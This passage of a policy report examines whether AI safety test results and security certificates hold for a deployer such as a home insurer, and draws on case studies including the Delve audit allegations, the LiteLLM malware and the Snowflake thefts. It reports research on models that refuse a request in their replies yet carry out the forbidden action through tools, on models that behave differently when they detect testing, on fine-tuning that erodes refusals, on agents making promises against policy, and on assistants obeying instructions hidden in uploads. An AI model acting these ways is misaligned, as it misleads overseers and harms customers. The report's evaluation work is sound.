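The insurer might also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples such as past conversations that staff handled well. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two sets of about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers. They saved 150 versions during training and tested them with 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially in every case, although the training examples contained nothing harmful. Compliance also varied by chance. In the most extreme case, training runs that differed only in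 their random seed produced one model that complied with 73 per cent of the requests and another with 82 per cent.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe without affecting the usual quality checks. *SafeTune* (2026) trained a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87 to 57.5 per cent. A team that checked only the medical answers would have missed the drop in refusals. *SafeTune* could reverse much of that drop in seconds by adjusting the model's weights, but a deployer has to know about the problem before it can fix it.

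Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe, and different tests can give conflicting results for the same family of models. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, gave unsafe responses 61.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for the original and 4.8 per cent for another medical version. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), however, UltraMedical was the family whose safety consistently improved. These results may both be correct, because the tests used different kinds of requests. A deployer that fine-tunes a model can't assume the original's refusal rate still applies, and needs to test for the kinds of harm its own product could cause.

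### Instructions and tools

Most safety evaluations have measured what a model writes, but a model that refuses a request in writing may still carry it out with its tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated tools in fields such as finance and human resources and made requests that the models should have refused. They used three system prompts: one was neutral, one reminded the model to check that each action was authorised, and one urged it to use its tools freely.

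| Model | Neutral instructions | Safety reminder | Encouragement to use tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| The other four models | 21–33% | 38–64% | 15–50% |

A few sentences in the system prompt, which the deployer writes, made a difference of 57 percentage points in the share of interactions in which GPT-5.2 attempted no forbidden action. Even with the safety reminder, the six models refused the request in their text but carried out the forbidden action in a total of 219 cases. Anyone who read only the conversation would have marked those cases as safe.

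The gap between Claude and the other models is weaker evidence of a difference in judgement than it seems. Claude often used no tools at all, and when the models did use a tool under neutral instructions, all six were safe only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. The whole experiment produced 17,420 usable results for about $120 in API fees, so such tests are cheap to run once somebody has written them.

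Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, come closer to measuring how well a published refusal rate carries over to a deployer's own system. They gave five open models the same harmful requests in plain chat and with tools available. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 per cent led to an unsafe action once it had tools.

The loss seems smaller in leading commercial models, at least for tools that only inspect things. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models tools for examining images, such as zooming in and reading text. With the tools, the rate of failing to refuse rose in every model, by 5.7 percentage points on average. It rose from 14.6 to 16.8 per cent in GPT-5.4 and from 20.8 to 25.5 per cent in Claude Opus 4.7. A fake zoom tool that returned the original picture had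 the same effect as a real one, so the tool's output probably was not the cause. A payment tool can do more harm than an inspection tool, so the insurer needs to run the assistant in a copy of its claims system and read the record of actions as well as the replies.

### Company rules and real customers

The insurer's most likely failures involve no harmful request. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three agents twelve routine tasks, including refunds, delivery enquiries and technical support, with no attacker. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that only 15 to 58 per cent of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, the tasks and the test environment. In the refund task, for example, the agent had to verify the customer and follow a special procedure for accounts with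 a risk flag, without revealing the flag.

The two institutes agreed on the tasks and the scoring but built their test environments separately. On the same six tasks, one agent got everything right in 58 per cent of runs in Singapore's environment and 35 per cent in Korea's. If the success rate differs that much between two teams that worked together, the insurer should not expect it to hold for its own claims system.

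Models have difficulty following a written company policy even when their instructions include all of it. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so about 72 per cent of the time, and its errors included wrongly blocking some things and wrongly allowing others. Sometimes the instructions also lack facts the model needs to apply the policy. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe actions that look proper to the agent but break a company rule because of something it cannot see. For example, an assistant might email a claim file to a policyholder's husband without knowing that the couple have separated.

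Tests of customer service can miss such failures too. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent that offered to cancel a non-refundable booking and add a $100 travel certificate, both against company policy. The customer accepted, but the agent never carried out the cancellation. The benchmark gave it full marks because the booking database was correct. An insurer that checked only its payment records would likewise miss an assistant's wrongly promising to cover a leaking pipe.

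A test can also cover a deployer's industry without covering what its product does. *OffTopicEval* (2025), which measures whether assistants stick to their purpose, includes an insurance assistant whose rules forbid it to handle payments, so the benchmark has no cases on when to approve a payment.

Finally, a provider testing its model has to guess how a deployer's customers will behave. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* acknowledges that evaluators often choose prompts because they are likely to cause failures, and that models sometimes work out that they are being tested and behave differently. It proposes simulating a new model's deployment as realistically as possible before release. That should bring the results closer to ordinary use, but they may still not reflect how a particular insurer's customers dispute water damage claims.

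*PersonaChatBench* (2026) shows what a more specific test might contain. It has 132 customer-service cases, including 71 in which the agent must approve or refuse by rule, 34 in which it must hand the case to someone else, 12 in which the customer misremembers a fact and 10 that require an identity check. Simulated customers with different personalities pressure the agent. In a pilot, their behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy let the agent offer to refer a refused case to a manager. The insurer could copy this structure with its own rules. After launch, it could read real conversations to find what the simulated customers had missed.

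### Which of the insurer's risks are covered

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue that deployment-relevant alignment cannot be inferred from model-level evaluation alone. For the insurer, this is truer of some risks than of others.

| Risk | Upstream coverage | What upstream tests leave open | What the insurer can test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Good | Whether refusals hold with the insurer's documents, fine-tuning and tools | A few dozen plainly harmful requests to the finished assistant |
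| Offensive output | Partial | The effect of angry customers, the host's filters and fine-tuning | Replies to real complaints, with names removed |
| Obeying instructions hidden in an upload | Partial | What the assistant could do with the insurer's tools if it obeyed | Doctored invoices in a copy of the claims system |
| Wrong policy advice | None | What this insurer's policies say | Questions whose answers claims staff have checked |
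| Wrongful payments or refunds | None | The insurer's payment rules and limits | Claims just inside and just outside the rules |
| Leaks of customer data | None | Which records the assistant can open, and who may see them | Requests from spouses, brokers and impostors, with a check of every record opened |

"None" means that upstream tests provide no evidence that this assistant is safe. They can still provide a warning, as the results on other companies' refund rules do. A good score under those rules is much weaker evidence, because it depends on rules and records the insurer doesn't share.

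### What to leave to the specialists

The first reason to leave the risks in the top row to specialists is that deployers normally get a model with its safeguards already in place. If it declines a question about chemical weapons, they cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or only refuses to share it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests of what a model can do before its developer adds safeguards from tests of whether the safeguards work. Even Bowen and colleagues, who are specialists, had no access to the models without safeguards and had to use a public set of chemistry questions instead.

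Expertise and cost also discourage deployers from running some safety tests themselves. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, which a home insurer would not spend to test a claims assistant.

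Specialist testing has serious weaknesses of its own. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks, often through a single connection that they share with other testers and that caps their requests. They also depend on the goodwill of the companies whose models they test. These are reasons to give the specialists more time and better access. The insurer has less access than the specialists and could not make up for what they miss.

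Findings about a model's abilities are also more likely to hold in a deployer's system than findings about the model's refusals. Access to home-insurance policies will not enable a model to design a pathogen, so if specialists have established that it can't, the insurer can rely on that. If the model can and the provider has trained it to refuse, the insurer is relying on behaviour that documents, fine-tuning and tools can all weaken. The insurer can skip the capability tests and spend an afternoon running the few dozen harmful requests. It should read its contract first, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or competitive use in terms broad enough to discourage outside testing.

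## Who pays for a certificate, and what software buyers do with it

The insurer's assistant also depends on companies other than the one that trained the model. One may store the conversations, and another may supply a gateway, the software that passes each message to a model and returns the reply. The insurer cannot inspect all its suppliers, so its purchasing team usually asks each for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Buyers were using these documents long before anyone certified AI, and their habits are some of the best available evidence of what deployers may do with an AI certificate.

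### How a seller gets a SOC 2 report

The seller decides which products the report will cover, then lists its controls, the things it does to protect data, such as closing a departing employee's accounts within a day. It pays an accounting firm to test those controls and give an opinion. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date, and a Type II report covers whether they also worked over a period, usually three months to a year. The seller sends the report to any customer who asks.

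ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, structured much like ISO/IEC 42001. A certification body, again hired by the seller, checks that the company assesses its risks and operates the controls it has selected. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Customers often see only the certificate, which describes its scope in a sentence or two. A Type II report, by comparison, describes each test and its result.

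A buyer accepts these documents in place of some of its own questions. If the gateway company has a report, the insurer's security team might ask it twenty questions, or none, instead of sending 200 and asking for evidence behind the important answers. Much of this reuse is sensible, because the gateway company's other customers would otherwise all ask the same things, such as how quickly it closes old accounts.

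Errors can enter at every step. The seller may leave the relevant product out of scope or an important control off the list, in which case the insurer will learn little from the report even if the auditor is honest. The auditor also checks only a sample of the evidence, which the seller supplies. Suppose 300 employees left during the year and the seller closed 12 of their accounts late. An auditor who checks 25 departures at random has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the 12. A control can also lapse the day after the audit period ends. Finally, the auditor has a reason not to look too hard, because it wants the seller to hire it again next year.

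### The accusations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. In March 2026 an anonymous former customer, DeepDelver, accused the company of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and passing them to firms that signed without checking (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*). The main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of clients' draft reports. The same clumsy sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and verdict before the client had supplied a description of its own company.

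In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor said it had been unable to test how the company announced changes in key staff, because there had been none during the period. In every report, the auditor also gave a similar reason for not testing the response to security incidents or the deletion of departing customers' data. Even if each company had a 95 per cent chance of having no changes in key staff during the period, the chance that all 259 had none would be less than two in a million.

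Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports. It says Delve collects evidence and provides a draft, and then independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final version. It adds that shared templates are normal because companies adopt a common set of controls. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders later called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" and that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had dropped Delve from its directory. Delve offered its customers free new audits and penetration tests (simulated attacks by hired specialists).

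The denial explains the shared wording of the controls, but not why 259 companies share the same history. However, the leaked files were drafts, so they cannot show on their own that no auditor tested anything afterwards. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) acknowledged in late May that the allegations were still unproven. A company could also have good security even if its report was worthless. *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), by Delve customer Scape, makes this point about Scape's own controls, though Scape has an interest in saying so.

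If DeepDelver's account is accurate, Delve first offered SOC 2 for $15,000. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. A company buying the customer's software would have seen the finished report but not the price.

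### What the buyers did

According to Chio, purchasing teams demand a SOC 2 report, then relax and move on once they have it. Some large technology companies seem to have accepted Delve-related documents in this way. Chio runs Coverbase, which sells software for assessing suppliers and gains if buyers lose confidence in SOC 2.

DeepDelver saw the same thing from the seller's side. Quite a few large customers recorded that the report existed without ever looking at it. Others asked for the documents behind it, including the results of a penetration test that had never taken place. DeepDelver's company could not answer honestly without endangering the sales, and it lost several of them during these reviews. This is one seller's recollection, and the seller admits to keeping quiet about answers it knew were false. But it suggests that buyers can respond very differently to the same report, and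 that the careful ones needed only ordinary follow-up questions to find the problem.

Such questions take little effort. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, recommends that companies pick five to ten of their own published controls at random and confirm that evidence for each exists. A buyer could ask a seller to do the same. DeepDelver alleges that more than half of the measures on the company's public security page were fictitious. If exactly half were, a random check of five would find at least one fictitious measure about 97 per cent of the time. If only a tenth were, a check of ten would find at least one about 65 per cent of the time.

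### The malware in LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway of the kind the insurer might use. It had hired Delve to obtain two security certifications, and it advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification to business customers, TechInformed reported. On 24 March 2026, five days after DeepDelver's article appeared, attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM containing malware to PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python software. The malware searched for passwords and cloud access keys and sent them to the attackers. The exposure lasted about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), and three hours according to an alert from NHS Digital (2026). In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that more than 2,500 organisations might have had credentials exposed.

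In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaff, trace the attack to Trivy, a third-party security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. LiteLLM had not locked Trivy to a specific version, so it picked up a compromised one. The scanner ran in an environment that also held the passwords for publishing new releases.

The evidence does not show that a bad certificate led to a security failure. The allegations about Delve do not establish that LiteLLM's own reports were wrong, and a careful audit might not have prevented the attack. Because a company chooses its own SOC 2 controls, an honest auditor could have found every listed control in order without asking how LiteLLM updated its scanner.

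LiteLLM soon announced that it would seek both certifications again with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and find its own independent auditor. Its new SOC 2 Type 2 report was available on 8 September (LiteLLM, 2026). Six weeks later, on 21 October, attackers published another malicious release. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that the attackers got in with a key that staff had accidentally made public in May and then failed to revoke. They also took advantage of a release-approval rule that LiteLLM had relaxed that week, although Wang notes that they had enough access to remove the rule themselves.

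Nobody has accused the second auditor of anything. A SOC 2 report covers a past period, so the September report could not have covered a rule that LiteLLM changed in October. The exposed key was already more than three months old when the report came out, but an auditor testing a sample of controls might miss one forgotten key. A buyer who took the report as assurance about October's software would have been mistaken, even if the report was entirely accurate.

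The deployers' own habits mattered more. In March, the malware reached people who had installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or whose other software had installed it that way. Anyone who had specified an earlier version was safe. Users of LiteLLM's cloud service and its official packaged image were also safe, and they probably included many of the business customers that LiteLLM advertised its certificates to. In October the attackers compromised the packaged images too, but deployers that stayed on an older version were again unaffected.

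Some of those exposed in March did not know they were using LiteLLM, because it came bundled with another program. They had never seen its certificate, so it could hardly have led them to test less. Buyers accepted reports that may have been worthless, but nothing in the case suggests that they would otherwise have examined LiteLLM's release process.

### A trust seal and a certified chip

Misleading certificates are much older than Delve. In the 2000s, websites could pay an organisation called TRUSTe to review their privacy practices and let them display its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested websites for spam and harmful downloads. It rated 5.4 per cent of the TRUSTe sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the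 others. (Edelman was an adviser to SiteAdvisor.)

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. An honest, well-known shop gains little from a seal, while an untrustworthy site may gain a lot, so if the check is easy to pass, untrustworthy sites will be the most eager to buy it. Sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average. The US Federal Trade Commission later found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. Edelman studied which sites buy certificates and did not measure whether visitors became less careful when they saw the seal. Nearly 95 per cent of the certified sites were still trustworthy.

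The second case involved much stricter certification. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described a flaw, known as ROCA, in Infineon chips used in identity cards, security tokens and computers. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. To save time, Infineon's software generated primes with a mathematical structure that made it far easier to work out the private key from the public one. The researchers estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost less than $100 in rented computing time, and that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would cost perhaps $20,000 to $40,000. Chips with the flaw had held certificates under two demanding government-backed schemes since at least 2012. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

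The researchers were outsiders who found the pattern by generating and studying large numbers of keys. Customers could in principle have done the same, though few would have had the skill. This complicates the case for shared audits, which rests on the idea that repeated testing by many buyers is wasteful. Suppose 100 buyers each test a component, and each has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a flaw that the certifier missed. If they work independently, there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them finds it and can warn the rest. But no single buyer would do much testing for a 2 per cent chance of success. If they all stop because the component is certified, each may be acting sensibly, but the group loses most of its chance of catching the flaw. Something like this helped in the LiteLLM case, where an outside company, FutureSearch (2026), was the first to report the March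 malware to PyPI.

### How developers choose software without a certificate

Most open-source software has no certificate, so the way programmers choose it gives a rough idea of how much buyers would check an uncertified product. Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, interviewed 16 developers and surveyed 115 more about how they choose libraries, the ready-made components that programmers build into their products. They identified 26 factors, including the licence, the documentation and how actively the library is maintained. Many of these are signs of quality that a developer can read off a web page without testing anything.

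Developers do not seem to do much checking later either. *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (Kula, German and colleagues, 2018) found that 81.5 per cent of about 4,600 projects still used outdated libraries. When the researchers contacted developers whose projects depended on libraries with known security flaws, 69 per cent of those who replied had been unaware of the problem. For *"Always Contribute Back"* (2023), Wermke and colleagues interviewed 25 people who build commercial products with open-source components. Most had some policy or custom for bringing in outside code, but many wanted more time, dedicated staff or better tools to examine it properly.

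These findings suggest that t₀, the testing a buyer would do without a certificate, is often low, so a certificate has little testing to displace. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer adding a free library has less at stake than an insurer signing a contract, and the insurer can demand answers from a company trying to sell to it.

In open-source software, the closest thing to a certificate is a badge, a small image on a project's page that shows, for example, whether its automated tests pass. *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) examined nearly 300,000 packages and found that badges were mostly reliable when backed by a working tool. Projects that displayed their test coverage tended to have more tests, and those that displayed the state of their dependencies tended to have more up-to-date ones. *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software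 Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) found that projects with a badge warning about old dependencies upgraded them 1.4 times as often as projects without any such tool. Projects that received automatic upgrade proposals did so 1.6 times as often, although developers accepted only about a third of the proposals.

This looks like crowding in, though developers who care about upgrades may be more likely to install the badge. The result makes sense because the badge shows readers a specific fault they can fix, whereas a certificate mostly shows that somebody else has already checked, which leaves them nothing to do.

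Overall scores are harder to use. The OpenSSF Scorecard automatically rates open-source projects on practices such as code review. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan et al., 2023) found that packages with higher total scores had more reported vulnerabilities. This may be because well-run projects look harder for flaws and publish what they find. An insurer that chose the package with the fewest reported flaws could therefore choose one that nobody had examined. None of these studies measured whether developers tested a package less after seeing a good badge or score.

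### An experiment with pollution auditors

If certificates are unreliable because sellers pay for them, changing who pays should help. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

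The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. These plants no longer chose their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the technicians' readings.

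Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. In the earlier model's terms, better audits made the certificate more accurate and also raised the provider's true contribution.

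The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect what the auditor reports. The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell how much each would have achieved alone, though reports did become more truthful still when accuracy began to affect pay. In a back-check, a second technician can measure the same chimney and expect roughly the same answer. A SOC 2 back-check could work similarly, by asking again for the list of departed employees. It would be harder to agree on whether an auditor had been right that a model was unlikely to deceive its users.

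Officials read these audits, and the experiment did not test whether they inspected plants less once they could trust the reports. A more truthful certificate might well lead buyers to do less checking of their own. That crowding out would be harmless as long as buyers know what the certificate covers.

### Should AI developers hire their own certifiers?

Independent verification organisations could repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* developed the idea that governments could license private firms to check AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, in the versions now before American legislators, developers would usually choose and pay the firms that certify them. A firm competing for developers' business has a reason to be lenient. The article proposes requiring developers to carry liability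 insurance instead, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money.

A liability insurer can have a much stronger incentive than a certifier to investigate a developer carefully. Suppose a careless developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $100 million in damage, and a careful one has a 1 per cent chance. A certifier that wrongly calls the careless developer careful keeps its fee and pays none of the damage unless somebody sues it successfully. An insurer that makes the same mistake underprices the policy by $1 million a year, so it would have reason to spend several hundred thousand dollars on an investigation to avoid that.

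LawAI adds that insurers can sometimes have more reason to reduce risk than the firms they cover. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but has little reason to consider that benefit. An insurer that covers the whole street has a reason to consider it, because it would pay for all the fires. Similarly, an insurer covering several AI developers would gain from safety research that helps all of them.

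The most serious reply is that insurers may not know what they are insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot tell which models their customers use, for what purpose, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. On this view, insurers need independent verifiers, and replacing those verifiers with insurance would remove the evidence that premiums should be based on. Insurers' losses are also limited, so an insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million has no more reason to prevent a $10 billion catastrophe than a $100 million accident.

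*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, funded by the leading AI companies, that would enforce standards and review incidents. If six equal members shared all losses, a $600 million accident at one would cost each of them $100 million, so they would have good reason to watch one another. They would also understand each other's systems better than an ordinary insurer could. But they might agree on lax standards, particularly for harms to people who cannot sue. Dattani co-founded AIUC, the company that developed the AIUC-1 certificate and also works on AI insurance.

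Many participants in this debate have commercial interests in it. Fortune (2026) reports that AIUC and Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for licensed verifiers, help fund AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of leading AI developers. Desai, whose firm sells audits, would keep the present arrangement but require auditors to disclose their business ties, meet minimum qualifications and have their work independently reviewed. These are sensible requirements, but SOC 2 auditors already work under professional rules on independence, and if DeepDelver is right, those rules did not stop auditors from signing reports they had not checked.

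The Gujarat experiment points to another option. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would choose the auditors and have others repeat some of their tests. This would keep the specialists while preventing developers from replacing strict ones. Random assignment would be harder with a handful of developers and few qualified auditors, since each auditor might expect to be assigned the same developer again in a year or two and would perhaps want other work from it. Central payment and repeat tests would still be possible.

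For the home insurer, it also matters whose risks the liability insurance covers. A policy for the model's provider would give the underwriter (the company that issues the policy) a reason to examine the provider, but little reason to ask how the claims assistant handles a leaking pipe. If the policy covered the home insurer's own mistakes, the underwriter would have a reason to ask, and could offer a lower premium in return for test results on the finished assistant. If the underwriter gave that discount for the provider's certificate alone, it would be paying the home insurer to collect certificates. The home insurer, now covered for part of its losses, would then have even less reason to test.

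## Cloud services: the duties left with the customer

When the home insurer rents online storage for its claims conversations, the supplier's certificates cover only part of the work of keeping those conversations safe. The insurer has to do the rest, and cloud companies say so in their contracts and audit reports. Under this arrangement, called shared responsibility, the customer gets a written account of its remaining duties, which a certificate alone doesn't provide. Customers don't always carry out those duties.

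### How the work divides

A customer inherits a control, such as the lock on a data centre's door, when the supplier operates it for all its customers. The more of the system a customer rents, the more controls it inherits. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes three types of service in *Cloud Security* (2023).

| Type of service | What the supplier runs | What the insurer would still run |
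| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | Buildings, servers, storage and network equipment | The operating system, the claims software, user accounts and data |
| Platform | All of that, plus the operating system and programming tools | The claims software it builds, user accounts and data |
| Software | All of that, plus the finished claims software | User accounts, settings and the data it puts in |

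When an operating system needs a repair for a flaw, an insurer that rents infrastructure has to install the repair itself. If the insurer rents a platform or finished software, the supplier installs it. But the insurer has to manage its own user accounts whichever type of service it rents, because no supplier can know that a claims handler left the insurer yesterday, or that a contractor should see only water damage claims.

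The supplier and the customer share responsibility for some controls. For example, multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a user to give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. The supplier builds MFA into the login page, but the customer may have to switch it on.

Suppliers also rely on other companies' controls. Snowflake, an American company that stores and analyses other firms' data, runs its service in data centres belonging to larger cloud companies. Under the *Security Addendum* (2022) to its standard contract, Snowflake checks those buildings by reviewing the larger companies' audit reports. Reusing the reports is sensible because the locks and cameras protect every tenant in the same way.

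### The conditions in an audit report

A SOC 2 report usually lists "complementary user entity controls", which are things the auditor assumed customers would do. The auditor's favourable opinion depends on these controls, but the auditor does not check whether customers carry them out. For example, a report may conclude that only authorised people can reach stored data, on the assumption that each customer closes its departing employees' accounts. If a customer forgets to close an account, the former employee can still read the data, even though the report remains accurate.

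A careful insurer would write its own test for each item on the list. For example, it could compare the accounts on the service with its payroll to check the assumption about departing employees. A buyer who only records that the report exists, as some of DeepDelver's customers did, won't see the list.

AI auditors could publish a similar list. The auditor of the model behind the claims assistant might state that it assumed the insurer would cap payments, restrict which records the assistant can open, and rerun its tests after every update. The insurer would then know which tests the audit had not replaced, though it might have other duties under the law or its contract.

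### The thefts from Snowflake's customers

Between February and October 2024, hackers stole data from at least 165 Snowflake customers. Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026) names Ticketmaster and the retailer Neiman Marcus among the companies the hackers extorted or tried to extort. One of the hackers, Connor Moucka, also admitted stealing the call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers. According to the Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, the hackers stole billions of records in all.

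The hackers logged in with passwords that malware had collected from computers outside Snowflake. TechTarget reported that some of the passwords had been stolen as early as 2020, and that at least 79.7 per cent of the accounts the hackers used had credentials that were already exposed. The accounts did not require MFA, so a password was enough. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Mandiant traced every incident it handled to customers' stolen credentials and found no evidence that Snowflake's own systems had been breached.

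Snowflake had held an ISO 27001 certificate since May 2019, according to Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), and it promised an annual SOC 2 Type II audit in its 2022 contract terms. Mandiant's findings are consistent with both documents, because the certificate covers how Snowflake manages its own security, and the contract made customers responsible for their users' passwords and permissions.

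The same contract required customers to use MFA for data under special rules, such as payment card and health records, but did not expressly require it for other data. Snowflake's own staff had to use MFA to reach the cloud environment. A hurried buyer who read that could have assumed customers' accounts had the same protection. The buyer could have checked in a minute by trying to log in with only a password. The contract also let customers arrange a penetration test of their own accounts.

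Snowflake shared some of the blame. In a U.S. Senate (2024) letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised customers for old passwords and missing MFA, but also asked why Snowflake had not enforced MFA itself. Snowflake did not announce a setting that let administrators require MFA for every user in an account until July 2024, after the thefts had become public. It then made MFA the default for human users in accounts created from October 2024, and in December it said it would block password-only sign-ins by November 2025.

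This change moved part of the work from customers to the supplier. If 1,000 customers each have a 90 per cent chance of remembering to require MFA, about 100 will forget. Requiring it by default protects nearly all customers, and each can safely do less.

It's unclear whether Snowflake's certificates made any customer careless. The senators and Snowflake both discuss the missing MFA without connecting it to the certificates, and firms can forget MFA on uncertified services just as easily. The case does show that a customer's data can be exposed on a certified service when the customer neglects its share of the security work.

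### One authorisation for many agencies

The US government has gone further than private buyers by writing the reuse of security reviews into law. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011, lets agencies share one review of a cloud service.

The supplier first documents its controls and hires an accredited assessor to test them. An agency, or FedRAMP's director, then reviews the results and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Once FedRAMP has authorised the service, other agencies can reuse the same documents. Each agency still has to authorise its own use of the service and run the controls it is responsible for. The supplier keeps sending security reports, such as the results of scans for known flaws, and the agencies are supposed to review them.

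*Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, requires agencies to presume that the assessment in the package is adequate for systems at or below a stated impact level (low, moderate or high). If a service has a moderate authorisation, an agency has to accept the assessment when using the service for a moderate-impact system, but the presumption does not extend to a high-impact system.

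An agency can overcome the presumption by showing a "demonstrable need" for further security requirements, for example because a law applies only to its data, or by finding that the package is "wholly or substantially deficient". If it then does more work and issues a new authorisation, it has to record why the old package fell short. The presumption lasts only while the supplier meets its continuing obligations, and agency heads are still responsible for deciding what security they need.

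So the law deliberately crowds out one kind of testing, the agency's repetition of the supplier's assessment. This is harmless if the assessment is sound and agencies still do their own part of the work.

### What GAO found when it checked

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (June 2026) examined how the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Small Business Administration each supervised two cloud systems, one platform service and one software service. The agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for three of the eight systems. Full monitoring meant carrying out a monitoring plan, reviewing the supplier's reports, using tools to find known flaws, and reading audit logs, which record who did what on the system.

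In 2023, GAO asked similar questions about 15 systems at four other agencies. The table shows how many systems fully met each requirement, excluding those for which the agency had documented that it had no such duty.

| Monitoring task | 2023 audit | 2026 audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developed and carried out a plan | 11 of 15 | 7 of 8 |
| Reviewed the supplier's reports | 6 of 15 | 6 of 8 |
| Used tools to find known flaws | 9 of 10 | 6 of 8 |
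| Collected and reviewed audit logs | 11 of 13 | 5 of 8 |
| Met every applicable requirement | 3 of 15 | 3 of 8 |

The totals cannot show whether monitoring improved, because GAO looked at different agencies in 2023 and 2026 and changed its scoring. In 2023 it gave full marks to agencies that had "fully or largely" met a requirement, but in 2026 only to those that had fully met it. Neither group of agencies was a representative sample, so the results do not describe the government as a whole.

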